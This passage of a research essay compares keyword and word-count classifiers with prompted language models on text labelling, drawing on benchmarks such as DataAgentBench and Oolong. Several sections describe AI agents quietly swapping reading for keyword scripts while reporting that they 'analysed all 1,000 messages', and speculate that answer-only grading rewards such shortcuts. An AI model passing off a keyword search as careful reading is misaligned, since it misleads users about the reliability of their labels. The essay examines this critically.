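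The researchers therefore used keyword lists for the four concepts, so that a provision containing "E. coli" would get the label "Pathogen". The lists had a recall of 0.66 to 1 and a precision of 0.44 to 1. Only 20 labels in the test set involved these concepts, and the recall of 0.66 given for both firmness and pathogens is impossible with the two and four test examples reported for them. Still, it's plausible that a person who knows the subject can write a better rule for "Pathogen" than a model can learn from ten examples. A model that reads the provision with a good definition in its prompt would be harder for the keyword lists to beat.

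### Word counts trained on labelled texts

In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) compared a word-count classifier with prompted language models at sorting IT help desk requests into eight categories, such as "Hardware" and "Access". The word-count classifier got 84.7 percent of the labels right, while the best language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, got 47.7 percent.

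The word-count classifier used TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which scores a word higher the more often it occurs in a text and lower the more texts in the collection contain it. In its basic form, the score is the word's count in the text multiplied by ln(N / n), where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. If 600 of the company's 1,000 messages contain "please" and 10 contain "unsubscribe", one "please" scores 0.51 and one "unsubscribe" scores 4.61. Logistic regression then learns from labelled texts how strongly each word indicates each category.

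Such a classifier ignores most of the structure of a sentence, but it can use far more than five patterns. Gupta's version could use up to 100,000 words and two-word phrases. With enough labelled messages, the company's version could learn that "don't cancel" points away from a cancellation, without an employee having to think of that rule. It would certainly learn to use "Sent from form 7", and it could also learn the labellers' unwritten conventions.

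In the help-desk comparison, the word-count classifier had much more information than the prompted models. It learned from 33,486 labelled tickets, while the prompted models received the category names and at most 24 examples, three per category, with no definitions. Nobody could tell from the names alone what the help desk files under "Miscellaneous", "Internal Project" or "Administrative rights". Gupta makes this point too and warns against treating the performance gap as purely a difference in ability.

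Two other results from the same study support this explanation. The 24 examples raised Haiku's accuracy from 36.0 to 47.7 percent, so even a little information about the labels helped it a lot. (Always choosing the largest category would have scored about 28 percent.) DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the same tickets as the word-count classifier, scored 87.9 percent on the 1,000 tickets used to test the prompted models. That was 3 points above the word-count classifier, while Haiku with the 24 examples was 37 points below it.

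Gupta also checked whether the word-count classifier had memorised near-copies. About 7 percent of the test tickets had a near-duplicate in the training data. When Gupta kept similar tickets on the same side of the train-test split, the classifier's accuracy was 85.0 percent, so duplicates can't explain the gap.

The condition of the texts may be part of the reason. The public dataset had already been processed, and one ticket in it reads "password hello please help passwords guest thank". The ability to follow sentences is of little use on text like this. The four prompted models were also small or cheap. A stronger model might well score higher, but it would still have to infer what the category names mean.

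*OP-FED* (Kanganis and Keith, 2025) used stronger language models and much less training data. Three economics students labelled sentences from meetings of the committee that sets US interest rates. The five tasks included judging whether a sentence gives an opinion and whether the speaker favours tighter monetary policy (such as higher interest rates). Two of the tasks were to judge whether the student had needed to look beyond the sentence to label it. The language models received no labelled examples. The word-count classifier was again a logistic regression, tested on each quarter of the labelled sentences after training on the other three. The table gives accuracy in percent.

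| Task | Sentences | Always the most common label | Word counts | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an opinion? | 1,042 | 52 | 61 | 72 | 80 | 75 |
| Is it about monetary policy? | 485 | 56 | 60 | 74 | 74 | 76 |
| Did the policy label need context? | 242 | 59 | 80 | 28 | 24 | 47 |
| Stance on tighter policy | 159 | 59 | 31 | 47 | 61 | 29 |
| Did the stance label need context? | 162 | 85 | 73 | 28 | 29 | 15 |

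On the stance task, word counts scored 31 percent and DeepSeek 29, a difference of about three sentences. Both did far worse than always giving the most common answer. Claude Opus 4.1 beat that baseline by only 2 points, while individual human coders scored 79 to 89 percent. The word-count classifier had only about 120 sentences to learn from, and many sentences express a stance without using words that indicate it. For example, one speaker opposed tighter policy by saying "That sounds like a good idea."

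On the first two tasks, the models beat the word-count classifier by 11 to 19 points. The classifier did clearly better on the two tasks about context, but the models' scores there are so low that they probably have a cause other than poor reading. Opus was right on 24 percent of the answers about whether the policy label needed context. Reversing every answer to this yes-or-no question would have scored 76 percent, and always choosing the less common answer would have scored 41 percent. Opus's answers were therefore closely related to the coders' labels, but in the wrong direction, which suggests that it interpreted the question differently. The word-count classifier didn't have to interpret the question, because it had about 180 answers to learn from.

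Neither study tested the best current models. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which date from August 2025, so their scores on opinions and stances may well be out of date. The advantage of having seen labeled examples should last longer, because better reading comprehension doesn't reveal a labeling convention that nobody wrote down.

### Equal training data

The fairest way to compare word counts with language models is to train both on the same labelled texts. Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves (2025) did this in *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification*, using 22 topic and sentiment datasets. They trained three kinds of TF-IDF classifier, four small language models like BERT, and five larger open models, including Llama 3.1. One of the larger models had the highest score on 21 of the 22 datasets.

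The authors put the larger models' average advantage over word counts at about 7 percent. Their results table suggests that this is on the low side, since the gap between the best larger-model score and the best word-count score averages 11 points of macro-F1. The advantage also varies a lot, as these five datasets show.

| Dataset | Typical length in words | Best TF-IDF classifier | Best larger language model |
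|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers by field (WOS-5736) | 201 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| Newsgroup posts by topic (20NG) | 96 | 89.8 | 90.4 |
| News articles by topic (Reuters90) | 171 | 41.5 | 41.8 |
| Film-review sentences by sentiment (SST2) | 19 | 79.1 | 96.5 |
| Questions by type of answer (TREC) | 10 | 68.8 | 96.1 |

The near ties are all on longer texts sorted by topic. A 200-word summary of a chemistry paper probably contains many words that only chemists use, so counting them works almost as well as reading the summary. A ten-word question gives a word counter far fewer words to use. Length doesn't fully explain the results, because the larger models also led by 16 points on web pages that averaged 209 words. But the company's messages are short and need to be sorted by what the customer wants rather than by topic, so they are probably closer to the bottom of the table than to the top.

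Training and running the larger models took about 590 times as long, on average, as using word counts. An organisation with labelled data would have little reason to accept the extra time for a topic task like the first three.

The food-safety study by Hassani and colleagues also gave both methods the same training data, 688 labelled provisions. One of its baselines, called "keyword search", was a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) that learned which automatically extracted phrases go with which label, not a hand-written keyword list. The fine-tuned GPT-4o had higher precision and recall than this baseline, both on whether a provision mattered and on the three main groups of concepts. This is good evidence that a language model can beat trained keywords, but it isn't evidence about hand-written ones, which the study used only for the four rare concepts.

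The same study tested GPT-4o with definitions and five examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. Compared with the fine-tuned model, recall on whether a provision mattered rose from about 87 to 97 percent, but precision fell from 89 to 65 percent. Like the company's reader, the prompted model found nearly every provision that mattered but raised many false alarms, whereas training on labelled examples had made the fine-tuned model more selective.

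### A prompt against a trained classifier

Most people who ask a model to label texts don't fine-tune it, so they need to compare a prompted model with a trained classifier. The best evidence on that comparison is broader but less informative about word-count methods, because most of the trained classifiers are themselves language models.

Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, compared GPT-4 without examples to a logistic regression on four tasks in eight languages. Instead of word counts, the logistic regression used numbers from a small language model that represent the meaning of the whole text. GPT-4 did better at classifying the sentiment of tweets, with three labels. The logistic regression did better at sorting Bible verses into six topics and at two tasks that classified voice-assistant commands, one with 18 labels and one with 60. Its lead tended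 to grow with the number of labels.

Vajjala and Shimangaud suggest that the difference may be between subjective and topical tasks. Another possible reason is that most people agree on what "positive" means, whereas the boundaries between 60 kinds of command depend on who defined them. Ten labeled examples per category were enough for a small fine-tuned model to beat GPT-4 by more than 5 points on the Bible verses and on the 18-label task.

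Šuppa and Kopčan's more recent re-test of 24 papers distinguishes more clearly between methods that had learned from labelled data and methods that hadn't. Their prompted model, Jev, matched or beat the original paper's method on 12 of the 46 test sets. These were 4 of the 38 where the original method had learned from the paper's labelled data, and all 8 where it hadn't. The 8 may have been easier to match for other reasons, since they mostly involved plain yes-or-no judgements such as whether a statement is true. But the contrast is what one would expect if access to the labels matters more than the type of method.

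Jev is a specialised product that returns a probability for each possible answer, so its results may not carry over to general-purpose models. Šuppa and Kopčan also sent the same questions to three similar products, including one that OpenAI built on GPT-6. On most of the test sets, these products ranked the same as Jev against the paper's method and its prompted baseline.

They also measured how much of the gap could be closed with 500 labelled examples and a validation set. In 13 comparisons, using the labels to adjust Jev's probabilities and rewrite its questions closed a median of 72 percent of the gap to the paper's method. Training small language models on the same labels closed 59 percent, and fine-tuning a larger open model closed 97 percent. A prompted model can therefore recover much of what a trained classifier gains from labels, if someone uses the labels to improve the prompt.

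This evidence suggests that a word-count classifier trained on 800 of the company's labelled messages could match a model with a one-line prompt. It doesn't suggest the same for the five-pattern script, which hasn't learned from any of the labels. If the script scores higher anyway, the more likely reasons are those that apply to word rules in general, such as rare cancellations or gold labels that closely track whether a message contains the word "cancel".

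### Rules that a language model wrote

When someone openly asks a model for labelling rules, the rules may not label new texts as well as the model itself would. mySociety's rules for parliamentary motions reproduced all the model's labels on the 1,000 motions used to write them, but their F1 on new motions was only 0.80. The regular expressions for the leaders' speeches also fell short on new texts.

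The number of rules may partly explain this. The eight categories had 1,500 regular expressions, more than one for each motion used to write them. Many probably covered a phrase that appeared in only one or two motions. A rule like that removes an error from the first set but is little use on the second.

The model's own labels served as the answer key, so a rule that correctly tagged a motion the model had missed would have counted as an error. Testing whether rules can outperform the model that wrote them requires gold labels from another source.

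In *The ALCHEmist*, Huang and colleagues had language models write labelling programs for tasks such as spotting spam comments on YouTube, and compared the resulting system with asking a language model for each label. They report that their system did as well or better on a range of tasks, with an average improvement of 12.9 percent. Keywords are well suited to detecting comment spam, since much of it asks people to subscribe to a channel or follow a link.

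The system has a model write several programs for the same task, combines their answers statistically, and can use the combined labels to train a small classifier. Combining helps when the programs make different mistakes. If three programs are each right on 80 percent of the texts and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right on about 90 percent (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If all three search for nearly the same words, voting adds almost nothing. Three versions of the company's script would probably all contain "cancel" and "unsubscribe", and all of them would miss "Please close everything on my side."

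## How a request to label texts becomes a keyword script

mySociety and Huang and colleagues got labelling rules and programs from language models because they asked for them. A user who asks a model to read and label texts can end up with a program too, through a series of steps that each look reasonable.

### One run, step by step

Suppose an employee of the company opens a language-model product that can run code, uploads the 1,000 customer messages as messages.csv, and writes "Read each message and label it 'asks to cancel' or 'other'."

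The harness saves the file on a disk that the model's programs can open. It then gives the model the instruction and the file's name, but often not the messages themselves. (Some products paste a short file straight into the model's input, so the model has every message before it does anything else.)

The model then prints the first five rows to check the file's layout. This is good practice, because a program needs the column names, but five rows show little about how customers ask to cancel. If the rows are in no particular order, there is a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five is a cancellation request. Pandas, a common Python library for working with tables, also cuts long cells to about 50 characters by default when it prints them, so "This is my last month with you. Please close everything on my side" would break off partway through "everything".

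Now the model writes its script. This is a complete version of the earlier example, with the same five keywords:

```
df = pd.read_csv("messages.csv")
keywords = {"asks to cancel": ["cancel", "refund", "unsubscribe",
                               "terminate", "close my account"]}
def label(text):
    for category, words in keywords.items():
        if any(word in text.lower() for word in words):
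            return category
    return "other"
df["label"] = df["message"].apply(label)
print(df["label"].value_counts())
df.to_csv("labelled.csv", index=False)
```

The function converts each message to lower case and checks it for the keywords. It labels "Please don't cancel my plan, I've updated my card" as "asks to cancel" because it finds "cancel" and does not check for the "don't" before it. For the message that ends "Please close everything on my side", all five checks fail, so the function returns "other", which only means that no keyword matched. It would also return "other" for a message in German from a customer who wants to "kündigen" (cancel).

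Finally, the script prints two totals, which are 69 and 931 if it flags the same messages as the keyword rule in the earlier comparison. The model then writes its report from its input, which contains the employee's instruction, five messages (some of them cut short), the script and the totals. "I analysed all 1,000 messages, and 69 ask to cancel" would be a natural summary, but "analysed" could mean either reading the messages or searching them for keywords.

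### What pushes the run towards a script

In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) describe a harness that makes some of these steps likely. Their benchmark, DataAgentBench, has 104 questions about 17 datasets, and 87 of the questions require an agent to extract or interpret information in text. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) and Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simple harness of their own.

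In the Gemini harness, when a result is longer than 10,000 characters, the model receives only the first 10,000 and the location of a file containing the full result. The instructions require the model's code to open that file to get the rest. If the company's messages averaged 200 characters, the model would see 50 of them in the preview. It would have to write code to retrieve the other 950, and that code could just as easily search them for keywords.

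The code in that harness also had no way to call a language model. Python came with only two add-on libraries, and the researchers turned off network access so agents couldn't download the answers.

Cost is another likely pressure. To label the messages by reading them, the model has to write 1,000 labels with their message numbers, perhaps 8,000 tokens of output, whereas the script takes about 200. The messages themselves add about 50,000 tokens of input, at roughly four characters per token. If the model reads them in 20 batches and the harness resends the whole conversation each time, the model processes about 525,000 tokens in total, although many providers charge less for repeated text. Huang and colleagues' cost estimates for the two approaches show how large the difference can be. However, the idea that cost affects what a model does is an inference. Models aren't charged for tokens,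 so the pressure would have to come from their training or instructions.

A model can also skip items during a long labelling run. In a newsletter from QInsights, co-founder Susanne Friese describes asking GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 to label 150 people's answers to two survey questions. The models labelled the first 20 without gaps and then skipped more and more, leaving out about 30 percent of the cells. Friese has a commercial interest in the result, because QInsights sells its own tool for analysing interviews and surveys, and she doesn't mention keyword matching. But her experience suggests a legitimate reason for writing a loop, which gives every row a label even if the label is wrong.

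Instructions can also push a model towards code. The Gemini harness's instructions describe the model as a data analysis agent, require it to always use tools, and direct it to use Python for data processing as needed. Programming habits may add to this. *Taxi* (2026), which describes a system for searching the records of agents' work, notes that coding agents use exact-text and pattern searches "all the time" to explore code. Searching for an exact name is usually the right way to find a function, but it is a guess that models carry this habit over to customer messages.

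The role of training is also a guess. DataAgentBench marks a response as correct if it contains the right answer, however the agent found it. If developers use checks like this to reward models in training, a keyword script earns the same reward as careful reading whenever both give the same answer, and the script is quicker. But DataAgentBench is a test, and its results don't show how developers trained the three models.

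### When models choose code

*Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of instructions more directly, comparing ten ways of getting answers from six models on up to 14 tasks. One method added the sentence "Use code to answer the following question", and another asked for text instead. The models always followed these instructions in the two tasks the paper examined most closely. A third method gave the model OpenAI's Code Interpreter, which lets it run code but doesn't require it to.

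The tasks covered mathematics, logic puzzles, robot planning and symbol manipulation. The table gives GPT-4o's success rates in percent on six of them.

| Task | Question alone | Told to use text | Told to use code | Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying numbers | 37 | 38 | 100 | 84 |
| Counting letters | 24 | 71 | 100 | 89 |
| Making 24 from given numbers (Game 24) | 17 | 23 | 5 | 18 |
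| Working out a date from a short description | 90 | 88 | 64 | 76 |
| Working out who is telling the truth | 96 | 86 | 79 | 94 |
| Working out an order from clues | 89 | 91 | 79 | 82 |

With Code Interpreter, GPT-4o multiplied short numbers in text and long ones with code, and got both right. It made mistakes on medium-length numbers, where it often still used text. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 switched to code at shorter lengths and answered every multiplication correctly. In Game 24, GPT-4o never used code, while the two smaller models used it for most questions and did better. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence in the larger model. That's plausible, but the experiments measured only which method the models chose, not their confidence.

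A model told to use code may also write code that doesn't compute the answer. GPT-4o scored 5 percent on Game 24, largely because its programs set out the model's own guesses step by step instead of searching the possible combinations. A different prompt that encouraged code raised its score to 88 percent. The labelling equivalent would be a script that just lists 1,000 labels the model had typed out after reading the messages.

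None of the 14 tasks involves classifying texts by meaning, because the researchers chose tasks that a program can solve. The date task is probably the closest, since the model has to understand a few sentences before it can calculate anything. On that task, GPT-4o scored 24 points lower when told to use code than when told to use text, and GPT-4o-mini scored 28 points lower. When Code Interpreter was merely available, GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than with the question alone. According to Chen and colleagues, code restricts how a model can reason on tasks like this. If that's right, using code should lower accuracy at least as much on customer messages, where there may be nothing to calculate.

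The models in the study mostly had the opposite problem from the company's, as they tended to answer in text when they should have written a program. The multiplication results do suggest that models are more likely to write code for larger jobs, which could apply to labelling 1,000 messages. But labelling those messages involves many mostly easy problems rather than a single hard one like multiplying two long numbers, so the two tasks are only loosely comparable. The models tested are also from 2023 and 2024.

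Letting the models choose between code and text was unreliable. The researchers asked each model to rate its confidence in both methods and use the one it rated higher. GPT-4o's average score, measured relative to the best method on each task, rose from 80.6 to 86.9, but the average across all six models fell from 72.8 to 69.4. The best method overall was to have the model answer both ways and combine the answers, which takes more computation.

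*CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, trained a separate model to guide the choice. This raised GPT-4o's average score on 37 symbolic tasks from 53.3 to 86.4, above the 82.7 of OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. The result shows that a model can learn when to calculate, but not that the same training would teach it to read texts directly instead of using a program.

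### Regular expressions in DataAgentBench

The DataAgentBench results are more recent, and they are closer to the company's task because the agents had to work with large amounts of ordinary text. Ma and colleagues found that the agents almost always wrote regular expressions to extract information from the text. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a language model extract it instead, and only on one of the 17 collections.

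Some of the failures look like those of the company's script. In a collection of cancer records, a pattern for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE" and gave patients the wrong sex. In a collection of patents, dates appeared in forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019", and none of the agents' patterns covered them all. No agent answered any of the three patent questions correctly in the main test, though the patterns may not be the only reason, because these questions also require steps such as calculating moving averages or matching citations.

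The share of errors that came from bad patterns isn't known. GPT-5, acting as a judge, attributed 57 percent of 196 failed runs to a sound plan with a faulty implementation. That category includes bad patterns, but also arithmetic mistakes and wrongly joined tables. A person who checked 30 of the runs agreed exactly with the judge on 20.

Pulling a date out of a sentence is extraction rather than classification, and a pattern is often the right tool for it. Ma and colleagues interviewed companies building data agents. One company planned to use a language model to decide whether a support ticket concerned a production issue, but to use patterns or a name-recognition program to find version numbers such as "v2.1.3". Version numbers have a predictable form, but customers can describe a production issue in many ways.

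Claude called a model on only one collection, a set of news articles called agnews, which does require classification. Its four questions include how many business articles appeared per year in Europe and what fraction of one author's articles were about science and technology, and the agents had to work out each article's topic. Ma and colleagues don't report how the agents labelled the articles when they didn't call a model, so we can't tell from agnews how often keyword lists replaced reading.

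The scores are also inconclusive. Each model made five attempts at each of four agnews questions. Claude answered correctly in 9 of the 20 runs (45 percent), GPT-5.5 in 8 (40 percent) and Gemini in 5 (25 percent). When the researchers removed the hints about the data, GPT-5.5 moved ahead of Claude, with 45 percent against 35.

Those hints led the agents to inspect more of the data but didn't make their answers more accurate. In a collection of government contracts, the researchers had corrupted the identifiers in so many ways that no short pattern could repair them. Claude averaged 53.5 tool calls per run with a hint about this and 39.4 without it, while Gemini averaged 48.9 with it and 22.7 without. Claude's accuracy was 34 percent with the hints and 40 percent without them, and Gemini's was 40 percent with them and 42 percent without.

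### Survey answers in ChatGPT

Four published cases outside long-context benchmarks are relevant to the company's situation. One is DataAgentBench, and another is the session in which Lee, Ji and colleagues asked Claude Code about news coverage and it counted hardcoded keywords. Researchers could see what the programs did in both cases, but neither involved a request to read and label every text. In the other two, people gave survey answers to ChatGPT, and the evidence of how it processed them is much weaker.

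In *Using Generative AI for Survey Analysis* (2023), the hosts of the marketing show So What? upload survey answers about what people would do with leftover marketing money. They ask ChatGPT to find themes, make a chart and show its work. One host says that asking it to show its work makes it return Python code. The first attempt puts 28 answers in a catch-all category because they don't fit "predefined categories", although the hosts haven't defined any. The next largest category, data analytics and AI, has 18.

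After a network error, they run the same request again. This time ChatGPT displays the first five answers and counts the most common words, which are uninformative. It then writes that it needs to "read through the responses" and sort them by context, and produces new categories and counts, again with a leftover group.

This looks a lot like the company's run. That run produced categories that no one requested and a large leftover group, as a short word list would, and the second attempt starts by printing five rows. But the transcript doesn't include the code, so the keyword matching is an inference. ChatGPT could have printed all the answers and sorted them itself. It also discussed individual answers from the leftover group, including "puppies" and "unicorns", so at least some of them had reached the model.

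The fourth case is a medical study, *Free-Text Responses in a Nationally Representative Experimental Survey about End-of-Life Care Choices* (Goldberg, Macis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers read 200 survey answers about choosing care for a dying person, wrote a codebook, and asked ChatGPT-4o to use it to code all 3,931 answers. ChatGPT produced themes in under 10 seconds. That may be long enough to list themes, but labeling each answer separately would have required writing almost 400 labels per second. The researchers also asked ChatGPT how it had done the coding, but the article doesn't print its answer or any code.

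The other evidence is mixed. The researchers asked for keyword counts, so counting words was not a shortcut there. ChatGPT first counted 1,984 uses of "life", while the analysis program NVivo found 2,051. When told of the difference, ChatGPT replied that it had missed cases where punctuation followed the word. A program that splits text at spaces would make this mistake. But people presumably ended many sentences with "life", so such a program would probably miss more than 67 cases. Models' accounts of their own procedures are also unreliable.

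ChatGPT also merged quotations from different people and invented others. A script that copied answers from the file wouldn't produce invented quotations, so the model probably wrote at least some of them itself. The answers contained about 82,000 words, close to the most that GPT-4o could accept at once, and it isn't clear that the model had them all in its input. The results that Goldberg and colleagues received may have come from the model reading the answers, from a script, or from both.

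### Forced fallbacks and chosen shortcuts

A model has three main ways to get all the texts read. It can print them in batches and read them itself, write a program that makes a model call for each text, or start helper agents if the harness provides them. A keyword script is a forced fallback only if all of these are unavailable or clearly impractical. Otherwise, it is a shortcut the model chose.

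By this test, the limits in the Gemini harness wouldn't force the company to use a script. The model's programs couldn't call another model, but the model itself could read all 1,000 messages in 20 printouts of 50. The messages total 50,000 tokens, well within what current leading models accept. By contrast, one DataAgentBench collection contains 95 megabytes of text about software vulnerabilities. At 10,000 characters per printout, reading it all would take about 9,500 printouts and 24 million tokens, so an agent has little choice but to search most of it with a program.

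The survey on the marketing show is at the other extreme. The counts the hosts read out add up to 64 answers, not counting a few smaller groups, and most of the answers they quote are short. If ChatGPT used keywords there, it could easily have printed all the answers and read them instead. Lee and colleagues' 2,000 news articles fall in between, since Claude Code could have read them in batches, but at considerable cost.

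The remedy depends on whether the model was forced to fall back on a script or chose to. If it was forced, the company has to change the harness, for example by giving programs a way to call a model. Ma and colleagues make a similar proposal, which is to offer extraction by a language model as a ready-made tool. If the model chose the script, a new tool may not be enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could call a model throughout DataAgentBench and did so on only one collection, although patterns were a reasonable choice for some of the others.

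Even when a model has to fall back on keywords, it is using an undisclosed shortcut if it presents the labels as the result of reading. Some harnesses make disclosure difficult. In DataAgentBench, Gemini's instructions require it to return only the final answer, with no explanation, so a user who sees only that answer can't tell whether a model read the texts or a program searched them.

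## The Oolong experiments: agents with and without calls to a model

In DataAgentBench, Claude's programs could call a model and Gemini's could not, but the two agents also differed in nearly everything else. A better test would keep the model, texts and programming environment the same and change only whether the code can call a model. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) ran nearly this test in *Recursive Language Models*, using Oolong, a benchmark from November 2025 whose questions mostly depend on classifying a long list of short texts.

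### What Oolong asks

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) built the *OOLONG* benchmark to test whether models can work through a long input in which nearly every line matters. For the main part of the benchmark, they packed items from ten existing classification datasets, such as spam text messages, news stories and film reviews, into inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. Each line has a date, a user number and one item, without its label. The model has to answer a question about the whole list, such as which label is most common.

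Zhang and colleagues used TREC, a collection of short general-knowledge questions labeled by the type of answer each calls for: numeric value, location, human being, abbreviation, entity, or description and abstract concept. A keyword rule would get some of these right. For example, "how many" shows that "How many points make up a perfect fivepin bowling score?" calls for a number. But "Name 11 famous martyrs" calls for human beings without containing "who", and "What is the highest waterfall in the United States?" calls for a location without containing "where". When Cunha and colleagues used TREC, even classifiers trained on word counts scored far below the best larger language model. A keyword script should therefore label these questions clearly worse than a language model does.

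Bertsch and colleagues wanted each item to be easy on its own, so that wrong answers would reflect the length of the input. They had GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 4 Maverick label every item, and removed the items that both got wrong. Many of these had plainly incorrect gold labels, such as the app review "App force closing on changing THEME PLZ FIX!", which was labelled positive. The filter can have only a small effect on the results, since it removed at most 0.635 percent of any dataset and only two of the TREC questions. Any effect could favour models that read the text, because the filter removes items whose gold labels would not match those models' answers.

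Some of the benchmark's questions, such as which user or date appears most often, don't depend on the labels. A program can answer these perfectly by counting user numbers or dates, without interpreting the text or using keywords.

If the answer is a label, a date, a user or a comparison, it is either right or wrong. If it is a number, the score is

score = 0.75^|y − ŷ|

where y is the correct number and ŷ is the model's answer. An answer that is off by one scores 0.75, one that is off by two scores 0.56, and one that is off by ten scores 0.06.

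### Why long inputs lower the scores

Models that read the whole input directly score much lower on longer inputs. GPT-5 scored 85.6 on inputs of 8,000 tokens, 61.2 on 64,000 and 46.4 on 128,000. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model that Bertsch and colleagues tested, fell from 90.9 at 8,000 tokens to 62.4 at 128,000.

Incorrect labels explain only a small part of this. When the researchers printed the gold label next to each item, four models' scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain wasn't consistently larger on longer inputs. The models mostly failed at finding and counting the relevant lines. With inputs of 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 also attempted only 32 percent of the questions and called the rest impossible or impractical, and Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of output tokens before answering 64 percent of them.

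A program counts reliably, which gives it an advantage here that is separate from labelling. An agent that labels the items badly but counts with code could score higher than a model that labels every item correctly but has to count without code. The company's 1,000 messages come to about 50,000 tokens, a length at which GPT-5's scores were already falling. If the company wants to know how many customers asked to cancel, it should have the model label each message, in batches, and use a program to count the labels.

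### How wrong labels can give the right count

Oolong scores the answer to the question, not the individual labels. A classifier's count for a label is its true positives plus its false positives (TP + FP), and the correct count is the true positives plus the false negatives (TP + FN), so the error in the count is FP − FN. The count is exact when the classifier wrongly adds as many items as it misses, even if it makes many errors of both kinds.

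Suppose 20 of 100 items have a given label. A keyword rule finds 12 of them, misses 8 and wrongly includes 8 others. A model that reads every item finds 18, misses 2 and wrongly includes none.

| | Found | Missed | Wrongly added | Count | F1 | Oolong score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 12 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Reader | 18 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

The rule gets full marks for the count even though 40 percent of the items it flagged are wrong.

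A classifier can make even more errors and still answer a comparison question correctly, because it only has to get the order of two labels right. In the company's example, 100 customers had asked to cancel, but the keyword rule flagged 69 messages and the reader flagged 167. Both would score practically zero on "How many messages ask to cancel?" and full marks on "Which label is more common?"

Errors are less likely to cancel exactly on a long list. If 521 of about 3,000 questions in the list have a given label, an answer of 511 is only 2 percent too low, but it scores 0.06. On lists that long, an agent probably gets most of its points from tasks whose answer is a label, a user or a comparison, and rough labels are often good enough for those.

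### The same model with three set-ups

Zhang and colleagues stored the user's text as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it directly into the model's input, as a normal chat does. The model receives the question and some basic facts about the text, such as its length, and then writes code to examine the text. The harness runs the code and shows the model the beginning of what it prints. The model can then write more code until it gives an answer.

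In the full version, the code can also call a function, llm_query, which sends a piece of text to a model and returns the reply. The main model can therefore write a loop that passes every item to llm_query, without any item entering its own input. In the GPT-5 runs, these calls went to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. The researchers also tested a code-only version without this function, and compared both versions with giving the model the whole text directly.

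The test had 50 TREC tasks of about 131,000 tokens each. One of the lists contained 3,182 questions.

| Set-up | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| Code only | 36.0 | 43.5 |
| Code with model calls | 56.0 | 48.0 |

Both models did best when their code could call a model. Without those calls, GPT-5 scored 8 points lower than when it read the text directly, while Qwen3-Coder scored 7.5 points higher. A GPT-5 task cost 14 cents on average with direct reading, 37 cents with code only and 43 cents with code that could call a model. Using code presumably cost more because the model needed several rounds of writing code and looking at the output.

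Zhang and colleagues write that the version without calls was "forced to use keyword heuristics" on tasks like these. Qwen3-Coder's 43.5 would be a case of keyword scripts outscoring a model that reads the text if the code-only runs did label by keyword and the 7.5-point lead is meaningful.

### What the code-only runs probably did

The researchers had the logs of the runs, so their description deserves some weight. But they don't report how many of the 50 code-only runs used keywords. The appendix only includes runs from versions that could call a model, and readers have no keyword list from these experiments to inspect.

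Keyword rules would not be surprising in the code-only version, because its prompt includes an example in which the code looks for sections containing the words "magic" or "number" and prints the start of each match. The prompt for the full version has examples in which the code sends pieces of text to a model, and it strongly encourages such calls. The two versions therefore differ in their examples as well as their tools. In a separate test on Oolong, Zhang and colleagues varied the examples in GPT-5's prompt and found that examples greatly improved both the score and the model's first attempt at breaking down the task, even when the examples had nothing to do with the task.

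A keyword script from a code-only agent would probably be closer to a chosen shortcut than a forced fallback. The direct-reading runs show that the whole list fits into both models' inputs, so the agent could have printed the questions in batches, labelled each batch itself and had the code add up the labels. The 3,182 questions come to roughly 310,000 characters, and an example in the code-only prompt prints 10,000 characters at once. At that rate, the agent would have needed about 31 printouts, or more if the harness cut them shorter, which would have been tedious. The prompt's example also made a keyword script more likely.

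The full version shows that models don't always prefer keywords when they have an alternative. Qwen3-Coder made thousands of model calls for basic tasks until the researchers added a warning to its prompt. Even with the warning, it averaged about 500 calls in the Oolong runs that it got right.

### Whether the differences are real

With 50 tasks, a score of 44 percent has a standard error of √(0.44 × 0.56 / 50), or about 7 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 10 points if they are independent. Qwen3-Coder's 7.5-point lead for code over direct reading and GPT-5's 8-point drop could therefore easily be due to chance. Only GPT-5's 20-point gain from model calls is about two standard errors. All the set-ups used the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison such as McNemar's test could be more precise, but it would need the individual results.

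The 50 tasks may also lack variety. Bertsch and colleagues made two lists of items per dataset at each length and asked 25 questions about each list. If Zhang and colleagues used those 50 questions, the scores come from only two lists. A rule that overcounts entities in one list could get several answers wrong, so the true uncertainty would be larger than 7 points.

Other results in the same paper are just as unstable. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, was given the list in a file and scored 52.0 with GPT-5 and 24.0 with Qwen3-Coder. This time, only GPT-5 did better than with direct reading. Allowing the called models to run code and make their own calls raised GPT-5's score slightly, to 58.0 with three levels of calls, but lowered Qwen3-Coder's to 32.0, less than it scored with no calls. Zhang and colleagues attribute this drop to Qwen3-Coder's frequent syntax errors.

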